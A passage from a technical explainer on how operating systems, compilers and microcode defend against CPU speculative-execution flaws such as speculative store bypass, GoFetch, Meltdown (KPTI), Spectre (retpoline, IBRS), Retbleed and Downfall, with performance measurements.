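3. The program reads X, follows the address, and uses the last 16 bits of what it finds to choose an entry in an array. The processor reads X too early and gets the address of K, so it loads the array entry that corresponds to part of the key.
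4. The processor discovers the overlap and repeats the work with M. The program's result is correct, but the first array entry is still in the cache, where the attacker can detect it by timing.

The countermeasure is Speculative Store Bypass Disable (SSBD), bit 2 of the same speculation register that holds some of the controls against Spectre. When the bit is set, a read cannot run speculatively until the processor knows the addresses of all earlier writes. A microcode update may add the bit, and on some processors trying to set it before the update causes an error, so the operating system has to check first that the bit is available.

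Intel advised operating systems to let each program request the protection, and virtual machine software to let each virtual machine decide for itself, rather than setting the bit for everything. The bit is most useful for a program that runs untrusted code and relies on the rules of a programming language to contain it, as a browser may do with JavaScript. Intel said in 2018 that it knew of no practical attack on operating systems, virtual machines or other programs that did not depend on such rules.

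The bit applies to a hardware thread, so to protect only one program, the kernel has to set it when that program starts running on the thread and clear it when another takes over. On some processors, setting the bit on one thread can also slow the other thread on the same core, so Intel recommends clearing it whenever a thread is idle. In its guidance, Intel says that the bit may reduce performance, but gives no figure.

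Some alternatives leave the optimisation on. A browser can put each website in a separate process, so one site's secrets are not in the same address space as another site's code. Programmers can also place an LFENCE, the barrier that Intel recommended as a defence against Spectre, between the write and the read. Intel advises doing this only where the risk is realistic.

### Apple's data-dependent prefetcher

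A prefetcher tries to load data into the cache before a program needs it. Most prefetchers use only the addresses a program has already accessed. If the program has read every tenth location in an array, the prefetcher loads the next one in the series. This method does not help with a linked list, where each item contains the address of the next and the addresses may follow no pattern. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the data itself. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher loads the data stored there.

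Apple's version checks every 64-bit value in a block of data that enters the nearest cache. It treats a value as a likely address if certain upper bits match those of the block's address, which roughly means that the value points to the same 4-gigabyte region of memory as the block.

The prefetcher undermines constant-time code, a standard defence in cryptography. Such code never uses a secret to choose a memory address or a branch, so that timing reveals nothing about the secret. In *GoFetch*, an attack that researchers published in March 2024, the attacker sends the program an input designed so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if a guess about part of the key is correct. If it is, the prefetcher loads from that address, and the attacker detects the load through the cache. The researchers recovered keys from four cryptographic implementations on Apple's M1 chip, including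 two designed to resist quantum computers, and found similar behaviour on the M2 and M3.

Programs can turn off the prefetcher themselves on the M3, but not on the M1 or M2, by using an Arm processor setting called data-independent timing (DIT). Sharma, Grossman and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out in *SplittingSecrets* that Arm's definition of DIT does not make clear whether it should cover this type of prefetcher. Intel's equivalent setting explicitly covers it, but only the kernel can set it, and Sharma et al. knew of no operating system that let programs request it.

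In April 2024, Hector Martin of Asahi Linux found a bit in an undocumented register that disables the prefetcher on the older chips. In a post quoted on TechBoards, he also reported that the prefetcher was already off while the kernel was running, which he took as a sign that Apple's designers were somewhat aware of the risk. Only a kernel can set the bit, and macOS did not support it at the time, so it helped only people who ran Linux. Goodin (2024), a technology journalist, cautioned that nobody yet knew what else the bit might turn off.

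Owners of an M1 could also run cryptographic programs on its slower efficiency cores, where the prefetcher does not operate. Sharma and colleagues instead propose a compiler change that splits each 64-bit secret into two halves and stores each half next to a fixed 32-bit prefix, so that no value in memory looks like a valid address. This needs no special privileges, but *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of 274%.

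### Turning a feature off for part of the time

Programs can reduce the slowdown from a disable bit by setting it only when they need it. Apple and Intel both recommend enabling their timing controls only for security-critical work. A program would turn the prefetcher off while it handles a key, then turn it back on.

Sprengers and colleagues argue that this does not fully protect secrets, because the prefetcher can read data that the program has not asked for. The processor normally moves memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so loading a harmless value may also bring part of a neighbouring key into the cache. A wrong guess by the branch predictor may load a secret during an otherwise harmless part of the program. Some prefetchers also examine the data they have just fetched, so an attacker could put the address of a secret in ordinary input. When the program reads the input, the prefetcher fetches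 the secret, examines it, and may leak it by treating it as another address.

They tested these possibilities on a research processor to which they had added versions of Apple's and Intel's prefetchers and two academic designs. Their versions follow other researchers' reconstructions, so the experiments don't prove that every attack works on the commercial chips. They do show that turning the prefetcher off only while a program uses a secret doesn't guarantee that the secret is safe. Keeping it off for the program's entire run prevents all these attacks, but the program loses the benefit of prefetching even for public data.

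The SecDMP design makes the prefetcher ignore secrets and leaves it on for everything else. Programmers mark the secret data in memory, and the hardware tags it when it is loaded. On the research processor, SecDMP increased the chip area by 0.5% and slowed the benchmarks by 0.36% on average and 3.3% at most. It requires new circuits, so it cannot protect existing M1 chips.

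## Why did Meltdown need a change to operating systems?

Meltdown is a flaw in the load path, the circuits that handle every read from memory. Customers can switch off a prefetcher if a vendor tells them to, but they could not switch off the load path, because a processor has to read memory. Operating system developers instead changed how memory is mapped so that a running program could not reach the kernel's data, even with the flaw.

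### The race behind the leak

When a program reads from memory, the processor checks the permission mark while it looks up the address. It also runs instructions out of order, so an instruction can start as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier ones have not finished. The processor then retires the instructions, or makes their results final, in the order the program lists them. If a read was forbidden, an affected processor raises the error only when that read retires, and then discards the results of every instruction after it.

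To leak the byte, the attacker's program has to access the page that corresponds to the byte's value before that happens. Lipp and colleagues found that the processor had sometimes already replaced the byte with a zero, so they made the attack retry whenever it read a zero.

The forbidden read raises an error that would normally end the attacker's program. Lipp and colleagues read 123 kilobytes a second when they caught this error with a handler. They reached their top speed, 503 kilobytes a second, by wrapping the read in a transaction using Intel's TSX feature, which cancelled the work without raising an error.

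According to *Kernel Isolation* (Gruss, Hansen and Gregg, 2018), AMD's processors also postpone the check but do not let later instructions use the forbidden data. Lipp and colleagues could not read kernel memory on AMD or ARM chips, though they thought a faster version of their attack might succeed.

### Could Intel have fixed the chips?

Lipp and colleagues considered changing the hardware. Turning off out-of-order execution would stop Meltdown, but they called the effect on performance "devastating". Making the processor finish the permission check before fetching the data would also stop it, but would delay every read.

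Lipp and colleagues preferred a new bit in one of the processor's control registers. If the bit were set, the kernel would have to occupy the upper half of the range of addresses, and programs the lower half. The processor could then tell from the address alone that a read was forbidden, without looking anything up. The researchers expected this to have very little effect on performance. Older operating systems would keep working because the bit would be off by default.

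It is less clear whether a microcode update could have fixed existing chips. Lipp and colleagues wrote that no documentation settled the question. Shortly before the researchers published the attack, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) reported that "it appears a microcode update can't address it".

For Meltdown, Intel (2018) recommended separate page tables and promised hardware support in future processors. It offered microcode updates for other attacks, including a close relative of Meltdown in which a program speculatively reads a control register it is not allowed to read. That attack uses a special instruction, RDMSR, and the update stops RDMSR from returning data to unprivileged programs. Meltdown uses MOV, an ordinary instruction for copying data. Processors generally decode such simple instructions with fixed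 circuits, so a match register would have nothing to intercept. This probably explains why Intel did not offer a microcode fix for Meltdown, but it is an inference from how the chips work, and Intel's analysis, last updated in 2021, does not quite confirm it.

Kernel developers also could not fix the problem by correcting faulty kernel code. As Intel pointed out in its advice to Linux developers, the whole attack runs inside the attacker's own program. The kernel could only change which data that program could reach.

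### A defence made for another attack

Researchers at Graz University of Technology had already designed a way to do this, called KAISER, to protect a different defence. Operating systems place the kernel at a random position in memory each time the machine starts, so that an attacker who finds a bug in the kernel does not know where the code to exploit is. Attackers could get round this by timing the processor's response to kernel addresses, which differed for addresses in use. KAISER removed the difference by taking nearly all of the kernel out of the program's page table. It also happened to stop Meltdown, as Lipp and colleagues confirmed by testing it on Linux.

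KAISER was a proof of concept, developed mainly on virtual machines and one type of Intel desktop system. Linux developers had to make it work on all the hardware Linux supports, and renamed it kernel page-table isolation (KPTI). Microsoft and Apple wrote their own versions from scratch. On Windows, some antivirus programs and drivers assumed that the kernel and the program shared one set of addresses, and Microsoft needed several updates to fix the resulting problems.

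### How KPTI works

Linux keeps two sets of page tables for each program. The kernel set covers the whole kernel and the program's own memory. The user set covers the program's memory and only the small part of the kernel that the processor needs for entering and leaving it. A register named CR3 tells the processor which set to use. Suppose that a program wants to read a file:

1. The program runs with the user tables. If it tries a Meltdown read on the kernel's data, the processor finds no translation for the address, so it has nothing to fetch.
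2. The program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor enters privileged mode and starts the kernel's entry code, which the user tables still cover.
3. The entry code writes the address of the kernel tables to CR3. The kernel can now reach all its data, as well as the program's memory, where it has to put the contents of the file.
4. The kernel reads the file.
5. The exit code writes the address of the user tables back to CR3, and the program continues.

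The kernel makes the same switches when a hardware interrupt or an error brings the processor into the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*, the kernel tables mark the program's memory as non-executable, so if a bug made the kernel skip the switch in step 5, the program would crash at its first instruction instead of running with the kernel exposed.

The difficult part was deciding what to leave in the user tables. KAISER had included every program's kernel stack, where the kernel keeps temporary data while serving that program, and Meltdown could have read it. KPTI instead uses small entry stacks, which are less likely to contain secrets because the kernel needs them only briefly. Linux also gathered everything that had to stay visible into one structure, which made it easier to check that nothing else was included.

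### The cost of switching

Each write to CR3 takes on the order of a hundred cycles, according to the Linux kernel documentation, and a system call needs two writes. On a processor core running at 3 billion cycles a second, a program that makes 5,000 calls a second would lose a million cycles, or 0.03% of the core's time. At 50,000 calls a second it would lose 0.3%, and at a million it would lose 6.7%.

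The actual slowdown is larger because, on older systems, every write to CR3 also empties the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recently used address translations. The processor then needs extra memory accesses to look up the translations again in the page tables. Process-context identifiers (PCIDs) label each translation with the set of tables it came from, so the processor can keep translations from both sets and use only those from the current one.

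Gruss and colleagues measured the effect with a program that worked through a block of memory while making system calls. At 50,000 calls a second per processor, the rate of the busiest services they studied at Netflix, the program ran 2.6% slower without PCIDs and 1.1% slower with them. On the 3 GHz core in the example above, that would be about 1,560 and 660 extra cycles per call, compared with 200 for the two switches alone. Most of the slowdown at this rate therefore seems to come from the side effects of switching.

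The slowdown exceeded 800% in the most extreme test, which made more than 10 million calls a second. Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, found that the processor was looking up translations during half of its cycles. Real programs are unlikely to make calls nearly that often.

### Measurements on real programs

The first widely reported figures were for the database PostgreSQL. In early January 2018, The Register reported slowdowns of 17% at best and 23% at worst on the query `SELECT 1`. This query only returns the number 1, so the server spends much of its time receiving requests and sending replies, both of which need the kernel. A query that searched a large table would probably have slowed down less.

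In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, Gregg (2018) tested busier workloads on Netflix's cloud servers. *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019) covers tests of individual kernel operations.

| Workload | Slowdown from KPTI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, `SELECT 1` | 17–23% | The Register |
| MySQL database benchmark, 75,000 system calls a second per processor, 8 processors | 5% | Gregg |
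| The same benchmark at the same rate, 64 processors | 3% | Gregg |
| An application under a stress test, 210,000 system calls a second per processor | 25% | Gregg |
| Average over a set of kernel operations | 22% | *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux’s core operations* |
| Reading from a file or similar source (`read`) | 59% | *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux’s core operations* |
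| Receiving data from a network connection (`recv`) | 63% | *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux’s core operations* |

The last three rows come from tests that do little except call the kernel, so they are close to a worst case. The rate of system calls does not fully predict the loss. Gregg's model, based on his own test program, predicted a loss of less than 12% for the stress test, but the actual loss was 25%. He traced the difference to translation lookups and guessed that the application was more sensitive to them than his test program. He also found that an extra loss of 1% to 10% could appear at a particular rate of calls, perhaps because the additional page tables pushed the program's data out of the cache.

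For Netflix's own services, many of which made fewer than 10,000 calls a second per processor, Gregg expected performance losses of 0.1% to 6%, and less than 2% after tuning. The tuning included using huge pages, which let each TLB entry cover more memory. In his test at 5,000 calls a second, the program lost 2.1% with KPTI alone and 0.5% with KPTI and PCIDs, but gained 3.0% once it also used huge pages. The gain came from the huge pages, which a machine without KPTI could also have used.

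KPTI was one of several possible sources of slowdown. Gregg also listed the microcode updates, the changes to cloud providers' virtual machine software, and the retpoline compiler changes. An owner who trusted every program on a machine could avoid the slowdown from KPTI by turning KPTI off with a startup option.

### What KPTI left exposed

Even with KAISER, a program can still use Meltdown to read the small part of the kernel that remains in its page tables. Lipp and colleagues said that this part holds no passwords or keys but may contain pointers, the addresses of other things in the kernel. A single pointer can be enough to reveal the kernel's location, which KAISER was originally designed to hide. They suggested routing every such pointer through a small piece of code at its own random position, so that a leaked pointer would reveal only where that code was.

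A more serious gap came from the assumption that a program cannot read what its page table does not map. Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, broke this assumption on some Intel processors. When a page table entry marks a page as not present in memory, these processors may ignore the mark during speculation and read whatever the nearest cache holds for the address left in the entry. Behrens (2022) explains in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* that operating systems could prevent this with almost no slowdown by ensuring that such entries never contain a usable address. Virtual machines were harder to protect because a customer's operating system writes its own page tables. The software that runs the virtual machines has to empty the nearest cache before handing over the processor, or risk leaking other customers' data.

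*Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) describes another leak, through the store buffer, where the processor holds data on its way to memory. The attacker attempts a read from an unrelated address that is bound to fail, and the processor briefly supplies a value that the kernel has just written. Removing the kernel from the page table does not prevent this, because the attacker never uses the kernel's address.

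### The fix in later chips

Intel built a defence against both Meltdown and Foreshadow into its next processors. These chips set a flag, RDCL_NO, to indicate that they do not need KPTI, so operating systems leave KPTI off by default. Minkin and colleagues tested one of the first such generations, Coffee Lake Refresh, and found that the new defence did not stop Fallout. The chips seemed more vulnerable to Fallout than older ones, possibly because of the changes Intel had made to block Meltdown.

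Behrens measured how much all the Linux defences together, including those against Spectre, slowed successive generations of processors. In his tests, Linux used KPTI on Intel's Broadwell (2014) and Skylake (2015) processors, but not on Cascade Lake (2019), newer Intel processors or any of the three AMD chips. On a benchmark that stresses the kernel, the total slowdown fell from over 30% on the older Intel processors to under 3% on the latest, mainly because the new chips no longer needed some of the defences that caused the largest slowdowns. Programs that mostly calculate and rarely call the kernel showed no meaningful slowdown on any of the processors.

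The browser benchmark's slowdown, by contrast, stayed between 15% and 25%, because it came from defences against Spectre and speculative store bypass that the newest processors still needed. In a later review, *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, Randal (2023) likewise judged Meltdown-type flaws manageable and Spectre-type flaws far harder to defend against.

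## Why did Spectre need compilers as well as microcode?

KPTI stops Meltdown by hiding the kernel's memory from the attacker's program. It doesn't stop Spectre, because in a Spectre attack the victim reads its own memory, which it needs to access. The defender has to prevent the processor from running the wrong part of the victim's code, or ensure that this code reveals nothing if it does run.

The two original forms of Spectre needed different defences. Bounds-check bypass attacks a program's array checks, and branch target injection attacks indirect branches. Intel added microcode controls over indirect branches but left programmers to defend against bounds-check bypass.

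### Why there was no switch for bounds-check bypass

An array bounds check is a conditional branch. Intel notes that an attacker can only make the processor run the code at the branch's target or the code immediately after the branch. In a bounds-check bypass, the processor runs the victim's ordinary array-reading code before the check finishes, using an out-of-bounds index.

To prevent this with a switch, Intel would have had to stop the processor from running ahead at any conditional branch. The processor cannot distinguish a comparison that protects a secret from one that checks whether a loop has finished, because both compare two numbers and then jump. Programs contain so many conditional branches that waiting at each one would slow down almost everything.

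Separating the attacker's predictions from the victim's would not help either, because the training takes place inside the victim's own code.

### Barriers and index masks

Intel recommended the LFENCE barrier, which programmers place between a bounds check and the code that relies on it. Intel analysed the Linux kernel and found only a handful of places that needed one, so it expected little effect on performance. It suggested finding these places with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. These tools also flag harmless code, so Intel advised that a person check the results.

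Linux developers also use index masking, which forces an index into the valid range without a branch. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a function rejects any index beyond the end of an array, then passes the index through a helper called `array_index_nospec`. If the array has 16 entries, an index of 5 stays 5, but an index of 1,000 becomes 0, even if the processor has wrongly guessed that the check will pass. The helper builds a number whose bits are all ones if the index is valid and all zeros if it is not, then combines that number with the index using a bitwise AND. The processor has to wait for the result of this arithmetic, whereas it would guess the outcome of a branch.

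A programmer can also allow the bad read and then erase the result. In an example from Intel, the program compares an index with the array's size, reads the array, and then uses a conditional move instruction to replace the value with zero if the index was too large. If the processor runs ahead with a bad index, it briefly reads the secret, but later instructions receive only the zero.

Intel mentions two limits of this method. First, the array size it relies on may be out of date. If the program has just reduced the size from 65,535 to 32, the processor may speculatively read the old size, as in speculative store bypass, and the conditional move would then treat an index of 1,000 as valid. Intel considers this leak theoretically possible. Second, conditional moves and similar arithmetic worked on Intel's processors in 2018, but Intel did not guarantee that they would work on later ones.

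A compiler could add barriers or masks automatically, but it generally doesn't know which indexes an attacker controls, so it would slow many harmless branches. A programmer can be more selective but may miss vulnerable code. According to *Spectre Side Channels* in the Linux kernel documentation, developers protect the kernel case by case and cannot guarantee that they have covered every attack.

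Some vulnerable code does not involve an array. When an interrupt reaches the Linux kernel, the entry code checks whether the processor was running an ordinary program or the kernel. An ordinary program could set the value in a register called GS, so if one was running, the code executes `swapgs` to replace that value with the kernel's own. The kernel then uses GS to find its data. If the processor wrongly predicts that it was already running the kernel, it skips `swapgs` and reads from an address the attacker has chosen. There is no index to mask, so the developers added LFENCE barriers to the entry code.

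### What branch target injection requires

Indirect branches are common. A sorting function in C, for example, often receives the address of a function that compares two items, and every comparison is then an indirect call. Compilers also insert indirect branches, so programmers may not know where all of them are.

Unlike a conditional branch, an indirect branch can send speculative execution to many addresses. On affected processors, the predictor looks up its prediction using only part of the branch's address. An attacker can therefore run an indirect branch in their own program at an address that shares that part with the kernel's branch. When the kernel reaches its own branch, the processor may speculatively jump to the destination that the attacker's branch left in the predictor.

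Intel's *Retpoline* lists five conditions for a successful exploit. They are easiest to follow with the kernel as the victim:

1. The victim has a secret. The kernel can reach the data of every program on the machine.
2. The attacker can refer to the secret, for example by passing its address to the kernel in a system call.
3. The reference is still usable when the victim reaches a vulnerable indirect branch. The address may, for example, still be in a register.
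4. The attacker makes the processor mispredict that branch and run a gadget, a fragment of code that leaks the secret, usually through the cache.
5. The gadget runs before the processor discovers its mistake.

An exploit needs all five, so removing one is enough. Retpoline removes the fourth.

Some of the other conditions are hard for an attacker to meet. Google engineer Turner points out in *Retpoline*, the original description of the technique, that the gadget has to be in memory the victim can reach, so the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the victim's code. The attacker also needs shared memory through which to observe the result. Turner thought the attack was a concern for operating systems but not much of one for most programs. Many machines run nearly identical copies of Linux or Windows, and the kernel can usually reach the attacking program's memory, which then serves as the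 shared memory.

Supervisor-Mode Execution Prevention (SMEP), a processor feature, makes the attack on a kernel harder. It stops the kernel from running an ordinary program's code, even speculatively, so the attacker has to find a gadget in the kernel rather than write one.

### The retpoline sequence

An x86 program cannot tell the processor not to predict the target of an indirect jump. Turner's idea was to let the processor make a prediction that the software controls.

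Retpoline does this with the return instruction, which normally ends a function and goes back to the code that called it. When a program calls a function, the processor records the return address both on the program's stack in memory and in the return stack buffer (RSB), a small store on the chip. At the end of the function, the processor uses the RSB copy as a prediction and starts running from there, then checks it against the copy on the stack. The two normally match, but a retpoline makes them differ.

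Suppose that a program needs to jump to the address in register rbx. An ordinary compiler would produce the single instruction `jmp *%rbx`. A compiler that supports retpoline produces something like this:

```
1           call  setup
2   trap:   pause
3           lfence
4           jmp   trap
5   setup:  mov   %rbx, (%rsp)
6           ret
```

- **Line 1** calls line 5. The destination is written into the instruction, so the processor doesn't need the indirect branch predictor. The call records the address of line 2 on the stack and in the RSB.
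- **Line 5** overwrites the copy on the stack with the address in rbx. The RSB still contains the address of line 2.
- **Line 6** returns. The processor takes its prediction from the RSB and starts running at line 2. Lines 2 to 4 form an endless loop, so speculation goes round in circles without touching any secret.
- The processor then reads the real return address from the stack and finds that its guess was wrong. It discards the loop and continues at the address in rbx, which is where the program wanted to go.

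The program reaches the right destination without using the attacker's entry in the indirect branch predictor. The name "retpoline" combines "return" and "trampoline" because speculation bounces in place.

Intel explains that LFENCE slows the program much less here than in ordinary code because lines 2 to 4 only ever run speculatively. Turner's version of the loop has no LFENCE, and its PAUSE is optional. The PAUSE keeps the useless loop from occupying parts of the processor that other work could use.

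An indirect call needs an extra step because the function must be able to return to its caller. The compiler adds an outer call, which records the real return address on the stack and in the RSB, and the sequence above then jumps to the function. When the function finishes, the processor predicts its return correctly.

Repeating the whole sequence at every indirect branch would make a program larger, so compilers can use one shared copy for each register instead. Sharing also lets the Linux kernel overwrite these copies with ordinary indirect branches at startup if the processor does not need retpoline.

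### What microcode supplied

Intel's other defence against branch target injection gives the operating system some control over the predictor. Existing chips had no such controls when Intel sold them, and Intel added them with microcode updates, the first of which it had to withdraw in January 2018. There are three controls:

| Control | How software uses it | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
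|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) | Sets bit 0 of the speculation control register | Less privileged software, or software on the core's other thread, controlling the kernel's indirect branch predictions | One program controlling the predictions of another at the same privilege level |
| Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors (STIBP) | Sets bit 1 of the same register | Software on one thread of a core controlling predictions on the other | Software that ran earlier on the same thread |
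| Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier (IBPB) | Writes to a separate command register | Software that ran before the command controlling later predictions on the same thread | Software on the core's other thread |

Suppose a malicious program attacks a password manager on the same computer. If the programs take turns on one thread, the kernel can issue an IBPB when it switches from the malicious program to the password manager. If they run at the same time on the two threads of a core, the password manager needs STIBP. If the malicious program attacks the kernel instead, the kernel can use IBRS.

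IBRS was awkward to use on chips that received it through microcode. Intel told operating system developers to write the IBRS bit after every change to a more privileged mode, because on some processors a bit set before the change did not protect against software that ran earlier. The kernel also had to clear the bit before a thread went to sleep, as it did with the bit against speculative store bypass.

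These controls don't change the program's code, so they work even for software that nobody can recompile, such as firmware. Linux turns on IBRS before it calls firmware, even if the rest of the kernel relies on retpoline.

### Comparing the costs

Retpoline slows a program at each indirect branch because the processor no longer benefits from prediction and cannot do useful work while it waits for the real destination. Turner found that on Intel processors the sequence took within a few cycles of an ordinary indirect branch with prediction turned off. The delay is therefore short if the destination is already in a register and long if it has to come from main memory. *In debt to Retpoline* (cyber.wtf, 2018) describes a smaller, indirect slowdown, in which the extra call may push an older entry out of the RSB and a later return in unrelated code may then be slow.

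Compilers can avoid some of this slowdown. If a branch nearly always goes to the same function, the program can compare the destination with that function's address, jump there directly if they match, and use the retpoline only if they differ. Compilers can choose these functions using measurements from earlier runs.

On the older chips, IBRS slows the kernel each time it starts or finishes serving a program. The kernel sets a bit in the control register on the way in and clears it on the way out, and the processor can't run later instructions until each write is complete. The restrictions may also slow the kernel's indirect branches while the bit is set. Whether IBRS or retpoline is faster therefore depends on the chip and the workload. Intel (2018) acknowledged that retpoline might perform better for certain workloads on many of its processors.

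In *x86/retpoline*, a January 2018 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Woodhouse (2018) recalled a plan to use retpoline on chips older than Skylake and IBRS from Skylake onwards, where IBRS was not "quite so horribly slow".

### Why retpoline is a hybrid

Retpoline is a software fix that works only if the processor predicts returns from the return stack buffer. Intel calls it a hybrid approach because some processors needed a microcode update before they did so reliably.

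The problem arises when the RSB is empty. The buffer has at least 16 entries on the processors Intel discusses. If a program makes 20 nested calls on a chip with 16 entries, the buffer keeps only the latest 16 return addresses. The first 16 returns use these up, so the buffer is empty at the 17th. Because waiting for the address from the stack was slow, Intel designed Broadwell and Skylake to fall back on the indirect branch predictor, according to cyber.wtf. Retpoline is meant to avoid that predictor.

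On Broadwell, the latest microcode makes returns predictable enough for retpoline. Skylake and its close relatives still had the fallback after the updates. Intel's list of affected chips includes several later generations, such as Kaby Lake and some versions of Coffee Lake.

Deep chains of calls can empty the RSB, and it may also be empty after a microcode update, an IBPB, or a deep sleep state. When the kernel switches from one program to another, the new program's returns don't match the calls recorded in the buffer. Programmers can handle these events by refilling the buffer, a technique Intel calls RSB stuffing. The code makes 16 calls in a row, each of which records the address of a harmless loop, and then restores the stack pointer.

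Linux refilled the buffer when it switched programs and when a virtual machine handed control back to the host. In slides, Arcangeli (2019) of Red Hat listed the cases this did not cover, including interrupts and ordinary code that returned more than 16 to 32 times in a row. He asked whether the remaining gaps made an attack through the kernel possible at all.

An operator who wants to move virtual machines between different servers may make every server look like the oldest model. The operating system inside a virtual machine then cannot detect from the model number that it may later run on a Skylake chip, so it may leave out the refilling. Intel provides a flag that the operator can set to signal this possibility.

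Retpoline is a compiler fix, so developers have to rebuild all the code it protects and rewrite by hand any indirect branches in assembly language. A company that has only the compiled program cannot apply it. A kernel built with an old compiler may lack most of the protection even with the retpoline option turned on, and Linux then reports the machine as still "Vulnerable".

### Retbleed

Koruyeh, Khasawneh and colleagues had already shown in *Spectre Returns! Speculation Attacks using the Return Stack Buffer* (2018) that attackers could exploit return prediction by placing misleading entries in the return stack buffer. Refilling the buffer when the processor switches between programs can remove these entries, but the buffer can still run empty later.

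Jerry Bryant, an Intel security director, wrote in July 2022 that the company's retpoline paper had identified the empty buffer as a potential risk when it first appeared on 3 January 2018. In the paper's August 2022 revision, Intel still rated the risk from deep call stacks as low, saying an attacker would need much more control over the program than in an ordinary branch target injection. Turner had also considered it a corner case that most programs could ignore.

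In *RETBLEED*, Wikner and Razavi (2022) demonstrated such an attack on fully patched Intel and AMD machines. They worked out when a return behaves like an indirect branch, then wrote a tool that searched the running Linux kernel for returns an attacker could exploit. It found many that an ordinary program could reach through system calls. To control the prediction, the attacker's program tries to branch to an address in the kernel. The branch fails because the program isn't allowed to run kernel code, but the address stays in the predictor. When a vulnerable return in the kernel uses that prediction, the processor speculatively runs a gadget at that address.

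Retbleed leaked 219 bytes a second on Intel's Coffee Lake and 3.9 kilobytes a second on AMD's Zen 2. Reading a megabyte of kernel memory at these speeds would take about 76 minutes on the Intel chip and just over four minutes on the AMD one. Both rates are slow compared with Meltdown's, but an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long, so an attacker who knows where to look can read one quickly.

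The Intel version needed a deep chain of calls to empty the RSB. On the affected AMD chips, an attacker could exploit any return regardless of call depth, Wikner told Dark Reading (*Researchers Devise New Speculative Execution Attacks Against Some Intel, AMD CPUs*). Intel's low rating therefore reflected a real obstacle on its own chips, but the researchers' tool made that obstacle much easier to overcome.

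According to Bryant, Windows was not affected because it used IBRS by default. Linux developers also turned to IBRS on the vulnerable Intel chips, as Ubuntu's *Retbleed* explains. Refilling the buffer more often would not have fully solved the problem, because a long enough series of returns can still empty it. On AMD, the developers replaced every return in the kernel with a jump to a single protected return.

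The Linux patches changed 68 files and added 1,783 lines, according to the researchers' account quoted in a forum thread titled *Restbleed*. They measured a slowdown of 14% with the AMD patches and 39% with the Intel ones. The Intel figure roughly indicates how much slowdown Linux had avoided by using retpoline instead of IBRS on those chips, although the quoted text does not describe the workload. Larabel (2022), in *Benchmarking The Linux Mitigated Performance For Retbleed*, also found that the PostgreSQL database was noticeably slower and that switching between programs took much longer.

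Linux later added call depth tracking, a lower-overhead alternative for the Intel chips. The kernel keeps using retpoline, counts its own calls and returns, and refills the RSB when it is nearly empty. The Linux kernel documentation's *RSB-related mitigations* lists this as an alternative to IBRS.

Retpoline may also depend on other undocumented behaviour. Researchers at Google found signs that a speculative write to the return address on the stack can affect how the processor predicts the return. They pointed out that the documents on retpoline cover only the RSB and the indirect branch predictor, so nobody outside the manufacturers knows the full order in which a processor checks its sources of predictions. Kaspersky's *Practical exploitation of Retbleed on AMD CPUs* describes how Matteo Rizzo and Andy Nguyen of Google made the AMD version of Retbleed more effective and practical without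 fundamentally changing its design.

### Enhanced IBRS

Intel's newer processors have a hardware version of IBRS called enhanced IBRS. The operating system sets the IBRS bit once at startup and leaves it on, instead of writing to a register on every system call. The processor then keeps less privileged software from controlling the kernel's predictions. Enhanced IBRS also protects each thread from the other thread on its core, so a separate STIBP setting is unnecessary. AMD has a similar feature, Automatic IBRS, but it does not protect ordinary programs, so Linux turns on STIBP for them separately.

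Linux normally turns off retpoline when it finds enhanced IBRS, as Intel recommends. The Linux documentation describes enhanced IBRS as more efficient. Retpoline also conflicts with Control-flow Enforcement Technology, a later Intel feature that detects attempts to hijack a program through its return addresses. These attacks overwrite a return address on the stack, as line 5 of the retpoline does, so the feature might flag a retpoline as an attack.

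Enhanced IBRS separates the kernel's branch predictions from those of ordinary programs, but it does not separate the branch history used to choose them. The processor predicts where an indirect branch will go from the branch's address and the branches that ran shortly before it, which it records in a branch history buffer. An attacker can therefore run a chosen series of branches and then make a system call, so that a kernel branch uses a prediction meant for a different kernel branch. This attack, Branch History Injection, can use only destinations that the kernel itself has left in the predictor.

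At first, the only known practical way to carry out the attack was through eBPF, a feature that lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel. Researchers later found attacks that worked even when ordinary users had no access to eBPF. For full protection, the Linux kernel documentation recommends either setting a further control bit, on processors that have one, or running a sequence of instructions that clears the branch history. Intel expects future processors to deal with the problem in hardware.

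Some newer chips with enhanced IBRS still fall back on the indirect branch predictor when the RSB is empty, but they use only predictions from the current privilege level. An attacker could combine this fallback with Branch History Injection, but clearing the branch history on entry to the kernel also prevents that. If an administrator chooses retpoline on such a chip, Linux has to turn the fallback off.

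An attack called Branch Privilege Injection has broken the isolation between privilege levels on Intel chips. Enhanced IBRS also does not separate two programs at the same privilege level, so the kernel still needs IBPB when it switches between them. In *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, Wikner (2024) found that a microcode bug on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove caused IBPB to leave some return predictions in place. He used them to attack one program from another.

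## When is microcode enough on its own?

Branch target injection needed changes to microcode, compilers and operating systems, but other flaws needed a change to only one of these. *Affected Processors*, Intel's table of security issues on the chips Intel still supports, labels the fix for each flaw "MCU" (a microcode update), "Software" or "MCU + Software".

Intel's labels show what an owner has to install for each flaw. Intel labels Retbleed "Software" on its Skylake servers, although Linux fixed it there by turning on IBRS, a control that a microcode update had added four years earlier.

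### Downfall

Downfall is a flaw in Intel's gather instructions, which load several scattered values, such as entries 3, 12, 70 and 500 of a table, into one vector register. When a gather runs speculatively and one of its reads fails, the processor may briefly fill the register with data that other vector instructions left behind. The attacker's program uses that data to choose a location to load into the cache, then recovers the data by timing memory reads, as in Meltdown.

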